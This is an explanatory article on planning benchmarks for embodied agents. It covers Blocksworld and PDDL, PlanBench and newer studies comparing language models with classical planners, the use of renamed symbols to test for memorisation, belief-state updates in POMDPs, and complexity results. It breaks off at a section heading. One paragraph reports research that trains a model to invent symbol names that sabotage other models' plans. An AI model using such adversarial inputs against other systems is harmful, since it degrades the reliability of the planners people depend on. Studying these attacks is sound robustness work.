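# Embodied-agent benchmarks: from fully observable symbolic planning to partial observability, multiple camera views and real robots

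## What is a planning benchmark, and what does the agent get to see?

An embodied agent is a computer system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body, such as a robot arm or a wheeled household robot. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A planning benchmark is a fixed set of planning problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress.

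Definitions of "embodied" vary. The survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) requires a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) includes on-screen avatars and smart glasses alongside robots, but excludes agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. Planning tests mostly concern robots, though the robot is very often simulated, and in the simplest tests it is only an imaginary hand that moves blocks.

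*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), which surveys 160 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a test suite, a dataset with a scoring protocol, or an interactive environment with a set of tasks. It excludes the models under test and bare simulators. So iGibson, a program that simulates the inside of a house, becomes a benchmark only when combined with something like 75 household tasks and a rule for success.

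### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is the standard small example in planning research, and many newer tests reuse it. It consists of blocks, a table and one hand. The hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Each block has room for one other block on top.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) gives the usual definition of a classical planning problem as a triple Π = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain is a pair D = ⟨P, A⟩, where P is the set of predicates, which are templates for facts such as "block x is on block y", and A is the set of actions. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A domain file holds the predicates and actions, which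 are shared across problems, and a problem file holds the objects, initial state and goal.

A simple planning problem has three blocks of equal size: red, blue and purple. Red and purple are on the table, with red in front of purple, and blue is on top of purple. The goal is to get purple on top of red.

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects red blue purple - block)
  (:init (ontable red) (ontable purple) (on blue purple)
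         (clear red) (clear blue) (handempty))
  (:goal (on purple red)))
```

The six facts after `:init` are the state, which is the complete set of facts that matter to the task at one moment. `(clear red)` means that nothing sits on the red block. Purple is not clear, so the file omits `(clear purple)`. Planners treat every unlisted fact as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. The file doesn't record that red stands in front of purple. Blocksworld has no predicate for this because the hand can reach any clear block wherever it stands, but the position matters once the agent sees the blocks through a camera.

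When the hand is empty, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, six in 4,051, and ten in almost 59 million, so a problem can become very large while the rules stay the same.

The rules are four actions: `pick-up` takes a block from the table, `put-down` returns it there, `stack` places the held block on another block, and `unstack` lifts a block off the one below. Here is `unstack`, after the Blocksworld file in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026):

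```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?upper ?lower - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?upper) (on ?upper ?lower))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?upper))
               (not (on ?upper ?lower))
               (holding ?upper) (clear ?lower)))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables. Replacing `?upper` with blue and `?lower` with purple gives one concrete action, `unstack blue purple`. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the hand can do this, and the effects are the changes it makes. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that tests language models on problems of this kind, divides the effects into add effects, which become true, and delete effects, which become false.

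A classical planner is a search program that takes the two files and returns a plan. Fast Downward is a common choice. For the three blocks, the shortest plan has four steps:

| Step | Action | Facts that must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `unstack blue purple` | blue on purple, blue clear, hand empty | hand holds blue; red and purple on table, both clear |
| 2 | `put-down blue` | hand holds blue | all three on table and clear; hand empty |
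| 3 | `pick-up purple` | purple on table, purple clear, hand empty | hand holds purple; red and blue on table, both clear |
| 4 | `stack purple red` | hand holds purple, red clear | purple on red; red and blue on table; purple and blue clear; hand empty |

A checker goes through the plan in the same way as the table. It starts from the listed facts, tests each action's preconditions in turn, and updates the facts. After the last step, it checks whether the facts include the goal. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) define validity for a much richer version of PDDL, with durations and continuous change, but they still require that every action can run when its turn comes and that the final state satisfies the goal. They built their checker for the third International Planning Competition, where it had to check several thousand plans.

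Suppose a model writes `unstack blue red` as its first step and gets the other three right. The fact "blue on red" is not in the state, so the checker rejects the plan at step one. Most planning benchmarks report a plan success rate, the share of problems for which the plan is valid for the true starting state and goal. Under that measure, this plan counts as a failure.

The checker is lenient in another respect. It has no answer key, so any plan that works will pass. Valmeekam and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, had to put an orange block on a red one. The reference plan took four actions. GPT-4's plan took six, because it first lifted the red block off a blue one for no reason, and the checker still marked it a success. (A separate test in the same benchmark does require the cheapest plan.)

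All this assumes that actions work. Merler and colleagues note that planners typically rely on low-level controllers to achieve each action's effects perfectly, which real controllers do not always do. A robot could therefore drop the blue block while carrying out a valid plan.

### The same blocks, seen four ways

So far the agent has been given the list of facts, which rarely happens outside a test. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a tutorial on learning by trial and error, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, a partial description that may omit something. An observation is whatever the agent receives, such as text, an image or several images. A problem is fully observable if the observations determine the complete state, and partially observable if they leave some facts unknown.

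If the agent receives the six facts as text, its observation is the full state, so any remaining difficulty is in the planning.

The agent might instead get one photograph, taken from the front with the camera level with the blocks. The purple block is hidden behind the red one, and the blue block appears directly above red. An agent that knows there are three blocks on the table and an empty hand can work out that purple must be behind red. But apart from a slight difference in apparent size, it cannot tell whether blue rests on red or on purple, so two of the thirteen arrangements fit the picture. A belief state is a list of the states that remain possible, with a probability for each where one is available. If the agent guesses that blue is on red, it will plan correctly from that guess and produce the same plan that failed at step one.

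In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026) build BW-PO, a benchmark centered on a problem they call depth ambiguity.

A second photograph, taken from the side, resolves the doubt by showing red and purple next to each other, with blue on purple. With only three blocks, the side photograph would have been enough by itself, but in larger scenes it may not be. Nguyen and colleagues designed their depth problems so that each of the two photographs is ambiguous alone and the pair determines the state. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, similarly describe their photographic tests as often partially observable in each image and fully observable only in the complete set. Calling a benchmark "partially observable" is therefore not much use without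 specifying whether that refers to one image, all the images or the whole episode. An agent with both photographs has every fact it needs, but it must still match the blocks between them and resolve an apparent contradiction.

In the final case, the table is at the far end of a room, behind a partition, and the agent starts at the door. Its first image contains no blocks, so it has to walk, turn and look, and remember what it saw from each place. Walking around the partition moves no blocks and brings the goal no closer in the PDDL sense, but the agent cannot plan without doing it. Choosing where to move or look to learn more is called active perception. Here, whether the observations together cover the full state depends on where the agent goes.

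### How benchmarks differ

These four versions already contain most of the features on which planning benchmarks differ. The input may be symbols or images, and the images may show one view or several. The input may contain every relevant fact or leave some out. The camera may stay where the researchers put it, or move with the agent. And the actions may take effect in a program or on a real robot. Five tests, all of them concerned with blocks or housework, show how freely these features combine:

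| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What settles the state | Camera | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, by Valmeekam and colleagues | text with the starting facts and the goal | the text | none | a program checks it |
| ViPlan's Blocksworld, by Merler and colleagues | one computer-made image per step, goal in words | the single image | not under the agent's control | a simulator carries it out |
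| ViPlan's household tasks, also by Merler and colleagues | one simulated camera image per step, goal in words | the image plus facts that the simulator supplies | moves with the robot | a simulator carries it out |
| Blocksworld-Real, by He and colleagues | four photographs, goal in words | usually the whole set | swept around the blocks beforehand | a program checks it |
| BW-PO, by Nguyen and colleagues | two photographs of the start, two of the goal | the pair | fixed | a program checks it |

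A benchmark may be called "real" because of its pictures or because of how actions are executed. He and colleagues stacked physical blocks in a robotics lab and photographed them with a camera on a robot arm, and the images include blur and bad colour. Nguyen and colleagues also used photographs. But both teams score a symbolic plan, which no robot has to carry out. ViPlan's household tasks use a simulated robot, but the simulator skips its arm movements and goes straight to a possible result of each action.

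The table doesn't show what help the simulator gives the agent. In those household tasks, some facts are out of view and the simulator supplies them. Facts that the agent's own sensors could not have supplied are called privileged information. The simulator can also help through the actions it offers. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) points to benchmarks that give the agent images but also simulator commands that are hard to implement reliably on a physical robot. One example is a "find" command for a whole category of object, which lets the agent skip most of the search.

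*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) finds that automated testing happens mostly in simulation, where researchers can reset an episode, run many at once and change one condition at a time. Trials on real robots include contact forces, sensor noise and hardware limits, which a simulator may miss. Even so, He and colleagues see a general shift from symbolic tests that show everything in a single view to tests with several views, hidden facts and real robots.

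Tests that use images involve two kinds of system. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It may choose the actions itself or only translate the images into facts for a classical planner. A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, with no list of facts in between. The idea that a robot might do without such a list is older than either kind of system. The AEI Team's survey, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), traces it to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that competent behaviour could come from closely coupling sensing and action rather than from an elaborate internal model of the world.

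Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on Blocksworld, a set of problems about stacking coloured blocks, because most claims that these models can plan came from common-sense tasks. When a model lists sensible steps for an everyday chore, the answer alone doesn't show whether it planned them or recalled one of the many descriptions in its training data. A program can generate Blocksworld problems in any number and at any size, state the rules in full, and check every answer without a human judge. It can also rename the blocks and actions with misleading words or random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

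## What do fully observable symbolic benchmarks measure, and how well do models now do?

A PlanBench prompt lists the actions and when each is allowed, gives one solved example, and then states the starting facts and the goal of a new problem. Everything the model needs is in the prompt, so it doesn't have to recognise a block in a picture, look behind anything or know how blocks behave. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) splits planning into two jobs: finding out which actions exist and what they do, and putting some of them in an order that reaches the goal. PlanBench supplies the actions, so it tests the second job.

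Ordering takes state tracking and search. State tracking means keeping the list of facts correct after every action, as the table for the three blocks did. A model that loses track will try to lift a block that has another on top of it. Search means choosing among actions when some lead to dead ends. Planning domains differ in how much search they need. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem, so a long Blocksworld plan mostly tests state tracking, unless the task also limits the plan's length. Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, needs much more search, because one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

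PlanBench usually phrases its problems in English. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL actions, and a plan checker such as VAL checks whether they solve the problem. If the program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues included eight kinds of test, such as judging whether a given plan works and replanning after an unexpected change. But the scores they have tracked since 2022 come from plan generation on a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

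### Early failures and the renamed blocks

OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 1% of those 600 problems and GPT-4 solved 34%. Further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems brought GPT-3 to only about 20%. Human volunteers did far better than any of the models.

The same study used the renamed problems, known as Mystery Blocksworld. A fact such as `(on blue purple)` might become `(p4 o3 o1)` everywhere it occurs. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems when the new names were misleading words and 2% when they were random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models relied on matching familiar patterns in text.

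In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could plan but struggled with the vocabulary. They gave it a key in the prompt for translating the strange words back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, and it solved 10% of the problems.

They mainly tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Until then the best score on the ordinary problems was 62.6%, from Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and no model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. It did much worse on larger problems, even with ordinary names, solving 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

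### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some of the plans run to more than 1,000 steps. The current version of the study includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

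Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plan. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The researchers then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string and ran the models again. This renaming does not affect the planners' scores.

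The table shows how many of 45 tasks the strongest planner and two of the models solved. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the original domain in its reasoning despite the random names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Did Gemini recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | yes |
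| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | no |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | no |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | no |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | yes |
| Spanner (collecting spanners, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | no |
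| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | yes |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks. DecStar solved 227, and GPT-5 was about level with LAMA, which solved 204. This level of performance is recent. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random names.

The lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu on Childsnack and Spanner, which Corrêa and colleagues describe as having repetitive action patterns, and 31 fewer on Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would bring the total to 253. Chance could also have affected the results, since there was only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, and its predecessor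 Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. It is fair to say that Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as good as the best planners, with different strengths, which is already a large improvement on the 2023 results.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they noticed that Gemini often used the simple Blocksworld recipe of moving everything to the table first. That produces long plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan instead. They built Blocksworld problems in which each starting tower holds at most one block that belongs in the goal tower, and the lowest block of the goal tower already stands on the table. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

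C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of blocks in the goal tower, the sum runs over every block b in T, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b. Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each goal block except the lowest needs two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In the three-block problem, T contains red and purple, and blue is the only covering block, so C = 2·1 + 2·(2 − 1) = 4, which is the length of the plan in the earlier table.

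Gemini still produced shortest plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks. LAMA began to fail or give longer plans at about 25, and a search method that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, against 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems also split into independent subproblems, one per tower, which suits a model that works through them in turn. On average across the series, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for 21%. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the subproblems interfered with each other, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Corrêa and colleagues hold that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task demands a shortest plan, and these results don't overturn that for problems in general.

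Bohnet and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model generates before its answer. Gemini used about 47 per step of the shortest plan in every type of problem, and many of its failures came where the reasoning was longest. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan one action at a time until it runs out of room. If so, large Blocksworld problems would test how long a model can track the facts correctly.

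### Could the models be remembering?

Training-data contamination means that a model saw the test material, or something very close to it, during training. Blocksworld is decades old and appears widely on the web, so a model might have memorised answers to particular problems or learned a good method for the domain. Newly generated tasks rule out memorised answers. Random names are meant to stop the model from using a learned method, but they work only if the model doesn't recognise the domain despite the new names.

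Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that, when the names were changed, it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone but never identified the other four domains. In those four, which it had apparently not recognised, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks than with the original names. They conclude that recalling a domain cannot account for the whole score.

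The table also supports them. If models relied mainly on recognising domains, the random names should hurt much less in the four recognised domains, but Gemini's net loss was seven tasks in both the recognised and unrecognised groups. However, a model could draw on something it learned about a domain without naming it in its reasoning, and Spanner was so easy for Gemini that its results there are weak evidence either way. The evidence does exclude the simplest form of the objection, that the model looks up stored answers.

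Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a graph puzzle, in which the table becomes a root node, each tower a branch, and the hand a node with room for one link. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it failed occasionally from around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

### Names still matter

In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, every model that could solve any tasks solved fewer with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

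Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names by replacing them in stages in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% with all the names intact, 47.5% with half replaced by meaningless tokens and 40% with all replaced. It never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. With only 40 problems the margins of error are wide, but the shortest plans were identical throughout, so harder planning cannot explain the drop.

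Random strings may not be the hardest names for a model to plan with. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make another model's plans fail. These names cut planning success by over 70%, even for strong reasoning models, far more than randomly chosen names did.

Two approaches can make models less dependent on familiar names. One is to have the model translate the problem into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) compared this with having models write the plan themselves, and found that renaming the terms in Blocksworld badly hurt direct planning but barely affected translation. The other is to have the model write a Python program for each domain, as Chen, Zenn and colleagues did in *Language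 Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025). Some of these programs worked better when the PDDL files contained only meaningless symbols, but in Blocksworld the programs that choose actions directly got worse.

How much the sensitivity to names matters depends on what the score is for. A household robot will deal with cups and shelves, so its model can reasonably use what it knows about them. But if the score is supposed to show that a model can follow any set of rules it is given, results on problems with familiar names overstate that ability.

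### PlanBench scores in 2026

At least one model now comes close to saturating PlanBench, meaning that the best scores are too high to tell strong systems apart. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models on four of PlanBench's problem sets. Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, scored between 97% and 99% on all four, including 97% on Mystery Blocksworld.

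GPT-5.4, also working without a planner, scored between 7% and 49%. When it wrote PDDL for a classical planner instead, it scored 90% on one set and 100% on the other three. The low scores probably understate what GPT-5.4 can do, because in the same study the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged about 77% on PlanBench without a planner, and GPT-5 solved 152 much larger renamed tasks in a study by Corrêa and colleagues.

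The grading may be part of the explanation. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer instead of checking it with VAL, which could reject a valid plan that takes a different route. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the results on PlanBench differed by up to 10 points. Each run also used only 50 problems. The Gemini result does suggest that small renamed problems no longer challenge the strongest models, but the plans need to be graded with a proper plan checker before anyone uses the scores to compare models.

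### What a plan costs

A classical planner runs on one processor core and solves many of these tasks in a few seconds. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the small problems on a personal computer, averaging 0.265 seconds each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Those prices are old, but Corrêa and colleagues still found that planners used orders of magnitude less energy and time than language models. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

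A planner with a sound search also guarantees that its plans are valid, whereas a language model's plan needs checking every time.

Models can be much cheaper to use if they do their work once per domain. The programs in the study by Chen and colleagues run without any further calls to the model. Their best combination solved 630 of 900 competition problems, against 557 for LAMA under the same time and memory limits. It could choose only permitted actions, so every plan it returned was valid. But some plans were poor, and for several Transport problems they were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve such programs over many rounds, with plan length as the target, and reports an average of 0.49 seconds per task and $1.82 per domain. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole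 field is moving towards planners that a language model writes and that hardly need the model afterwards.

### What the test leaves out

All of these results come from tasks that give the model a correct and complete description, which a robot in a kitchen does not start with. Someone has already decided which objects matter, named the predicates and written down what each action does.

Plain plan-generation tests also include only problems that have a solution. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 of their small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible and gave a full plan, which could not work, for 54. When the names in the problems were random, it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

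The model also commits to its whole plan at once. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with acting step by step. It described 50 tasks to the models in English and used hidden PDDL versions for checking. The model either returned a complete plan or carried out one action at a time through a set of tools, in which case a single action with unmet preconditions ended the attempt. The models tested were older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks with a complete plan, and no set-up solved more than 40% step by step. The models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks.

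Acting step by step should have been no harder than writing the full plan at once, since an agent could work out the plan first and then carry it out. The agents could also call a tool that showed the complete current state. They changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed attempts ended with an action that the current state did not allow.

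## What changes when part of the state is hidden?

In the last section's tests, the agent could always get the complete list of facts, but a robot fetching a mug usually can't. Suppose the mug is in one of four closed cupboards, A, B, C and D, and the robot has to open a cupboard to see inside. From its experience of the kitchen, it estimates the probabilities at 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

The plan "open A, take the mug from A" works half the time. What the robot needs is a rule that depends on what it sees: open A, take the mug if it is there, otherwise open B, and so on. A rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may find itself in is a policy. Searching the likeliest cupboard first takes, on average,

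1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.85 openings.

The reverse order takes 3.15.

A fixed list of actions can still work even if the robot ignores what it sees. The robot could open all four doors and reach into each cupboard in turn, if reaching into an empty one does no harm. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, call planners that look for such plans "conformant". The plans must work in every foreseeable case. This plan always takes four openings. A checker such as VAL would also reject it, because "take the mug from B" has an unmet precondition whenever B is empty.

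### The standard model

Researchers usually write such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the mug problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | mug in A, B, C or D |
| A | the actions | open one of the four cupboards |
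| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | opening a door never moves the mug |
| R(s, a) | expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s | −1 for each opening |
| Ω | the possible observations | "mug" or "no mug" |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observing o when action a has led to s′ | "mug" is certain if the robot opened the right cupboard, impossible otherwise |

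The task ends when the robot sees the mug. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize expected total reward, often with a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Classical planning is the special case with one known starting state and deterministic actions.

Because the agent can't see s, it keeps a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

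b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over every state the world may have been in gives the probability that the action led to s′. The factor O weights that probability by how likely the agent's observation is in s′. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all possible s′, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot opens A and sees no mug. Nothing has moved, so the sum for each cupboard is its old probability. O is 0 for A and 1 for the other three. That leaves 0.25 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D.

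If a poor camera makes the robot overlook a mug in front of it 20% of the time, O for A is 0.2 instead of 0. The four numerators become 0.10, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the new beliefs are about 0.17, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.17. A is now as likely as D, so it may make sense for the robot to search cupboard A again even though it looked empty.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which movement matters too. Four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A step east or west goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three identical squares. After two steps east without seeing the goal, it gives a probability of 0.736 to being on the easternmost square, because it would probably have reached the goal by then from either of the other two starting squares.

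A correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state. The agent can therefore discard its individual observations and choose actions from the belief alone.

### Acting in order to find out

Suppose the robot can also ask the mug's owner where it is, and asking counts as one action, like opening a door. Asking and then opening the right cupboard takes 2 actions. With the original probabilities, searching takes 1.85 actions on average, so the robot shouldn't ask. If all four cupboards are equally likely, searching takes 2.5 on average, so it should.

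Remembering only the most likely cupboard isn't enough to choose between searching and asking. With probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, A is still the best single guess, but searching means opening 2.44 cupboards on average, and asking is better. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both.

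A classical planner such as Fast Downward needs a definite starting state. When facts are missing, a system can guess the most likely state, plan for it, and replan when an observation contradicts the guess. For the original mug problem, this produces the best policy, at 1.85 openings. With four equally likely cupboards, it averages 2.5 instead of 2, because every plan assumes that the mug's position is known and so never includes asking where it is.

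Scoring also has to change, because one episode can't distinguish a good policy from a lucky one. A robot that always starts with D finds the mug on its first try one time in ten, so the score has to be an average over many hiding places. The best possible score may also be well below 100%. If each episode allows only two openings, the best policy finds the mug 75% of the time, while an agent that gets the mug's position from the simulator always succeeds.

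### How hard these problems are in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computing time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. The relevant classes, from smaller to larger, are PSPACE (memory grows as a power of the length), EXP (time grows exponentially), EXPSPACE (memory grows exponentially) and 2-EXP (time grows doubly exponentially, as in 2^(2^n)). A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

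Planning is hard even when the full state is visible. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a classical problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. The shortest plan may have exponentially many steps, too many to store in the polynomial memory that PSPACE allows. But a program can decide whether a plan exists without storing it. It tries each possible midway state, checks whether both halves of the plan are feasible, and splits each half in the same way, so it only has to hold a few states at once.

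An agent that isn't sure of the state has to plan for a set of possible states. With n facts there are 2^n states and 2^(2^n) sets of states, so ten facts give 1,024 states and a number of sets that is 309 digits long. A plan never needs to return to the same set, but it may have to pass through very many sets, and storing just one can take exponential memory. Haslum and Jonsson proved that planning without any observations is EXPSPACE-complete when the outcomes of actions are uncertain and can depend on the situation.

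Observations bring in a further difficulty, because the plan can branch. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, distinguishes the search trees for the two cases. For a list of actions, one good choice at each point is enough. For a branching plan, the search also needs an answer to everything the agent might see. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that with both complications together the problem is 2-EXP-complete. The results below are for plans that are certain to reach the goal:

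| What the agent can observe | One known start, fixed outcomes | Several possible starts, fixed outcomes | Uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXP |
| nothing | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| some facts | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

The mug problem belongs in the bottom row, middle column. In the first column, observation makes no difference, because an agent that knows the start and the effect of every action can work out every later state. Photographic tests also belong there if the complete set of images determines the state. Once an agent has combined the photographs correctly, the rest is ordinary Blocksworld planning, so any extra difficulty comes from reading the images.

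Planning becomes harder when a plan only has to be likely enough to succeed, instead of certain to. Rintanen reports a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can decide, for every problem without observations, whether some plan succeeds with at least a given probability. A longer plan may always raise the probability a little further, and there is no general limit on the length of plans to try. Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the difficulty in general either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, fast algorithms for several kinds of POMDP either cannot guarantee a result close to the best, or could do so only if some widely believed conjectures were false.

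*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the fully observed problem can be solved in polynomial time, while the partially observed version with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Both results are relative to the size of a table that lists every state. A PDDL file lists only facts and actions, so a short one, such as the file for ten blocks, can describe a huge number of states. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may therefore be impractically slow relative to the size of the file. For the same reason, this PSPACE result and Bylander's don't show that the two problems are equally hard.

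### What this means for a benchmark

A planning language's complexity class depends on the hardest problems it can express, and a benchmark may contain none of them. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) notes that the language used by classical planners is PSPACE-complete, but most of their benchmark problems are NP-complete or easier, and many planners handle them well. (NP covers problems whose solutions are quick to check.) Bylander showed that a slightly modified Blocksworld can be solved in polynomial time. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. Restrictions can also lower the complexity when facts are hidden. Haslum and Jonsson found that planning without observations drops back to PSPACE if the plans have a modest maximum length, or if every action always has the same effect.

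The mug problem is much easier to solve than the general case. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a policy as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. A tree that covers four openings has 15 nodes, so there are 4^15, or more than a billion, possible trees. But sorting the cupboards by how likely each is to hold the mug gives the best one. If the cupboards are in different rooms, sorting no longer works, because the time it takes to open one depends on where the robot is standing.

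Complexity classes also describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as problem size increases without limit. A benchmark has a fixed number of problems of fixed size, so a table of stored answers would solve all of them. The classes don't predict which problems are difficult for a language model, as GPT-4's failures on small Blocksworld problems showed.

When a large problem has hidden facts, researchers often can't compute the best policy, so they don't know the highest attainable score. If the best tested agent succeeds 60% of the time, it may be far from that limit or already close to it.

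### Four kinds of hidden information

Papers use "partially observable" for at least four situations, and they need different abilities.

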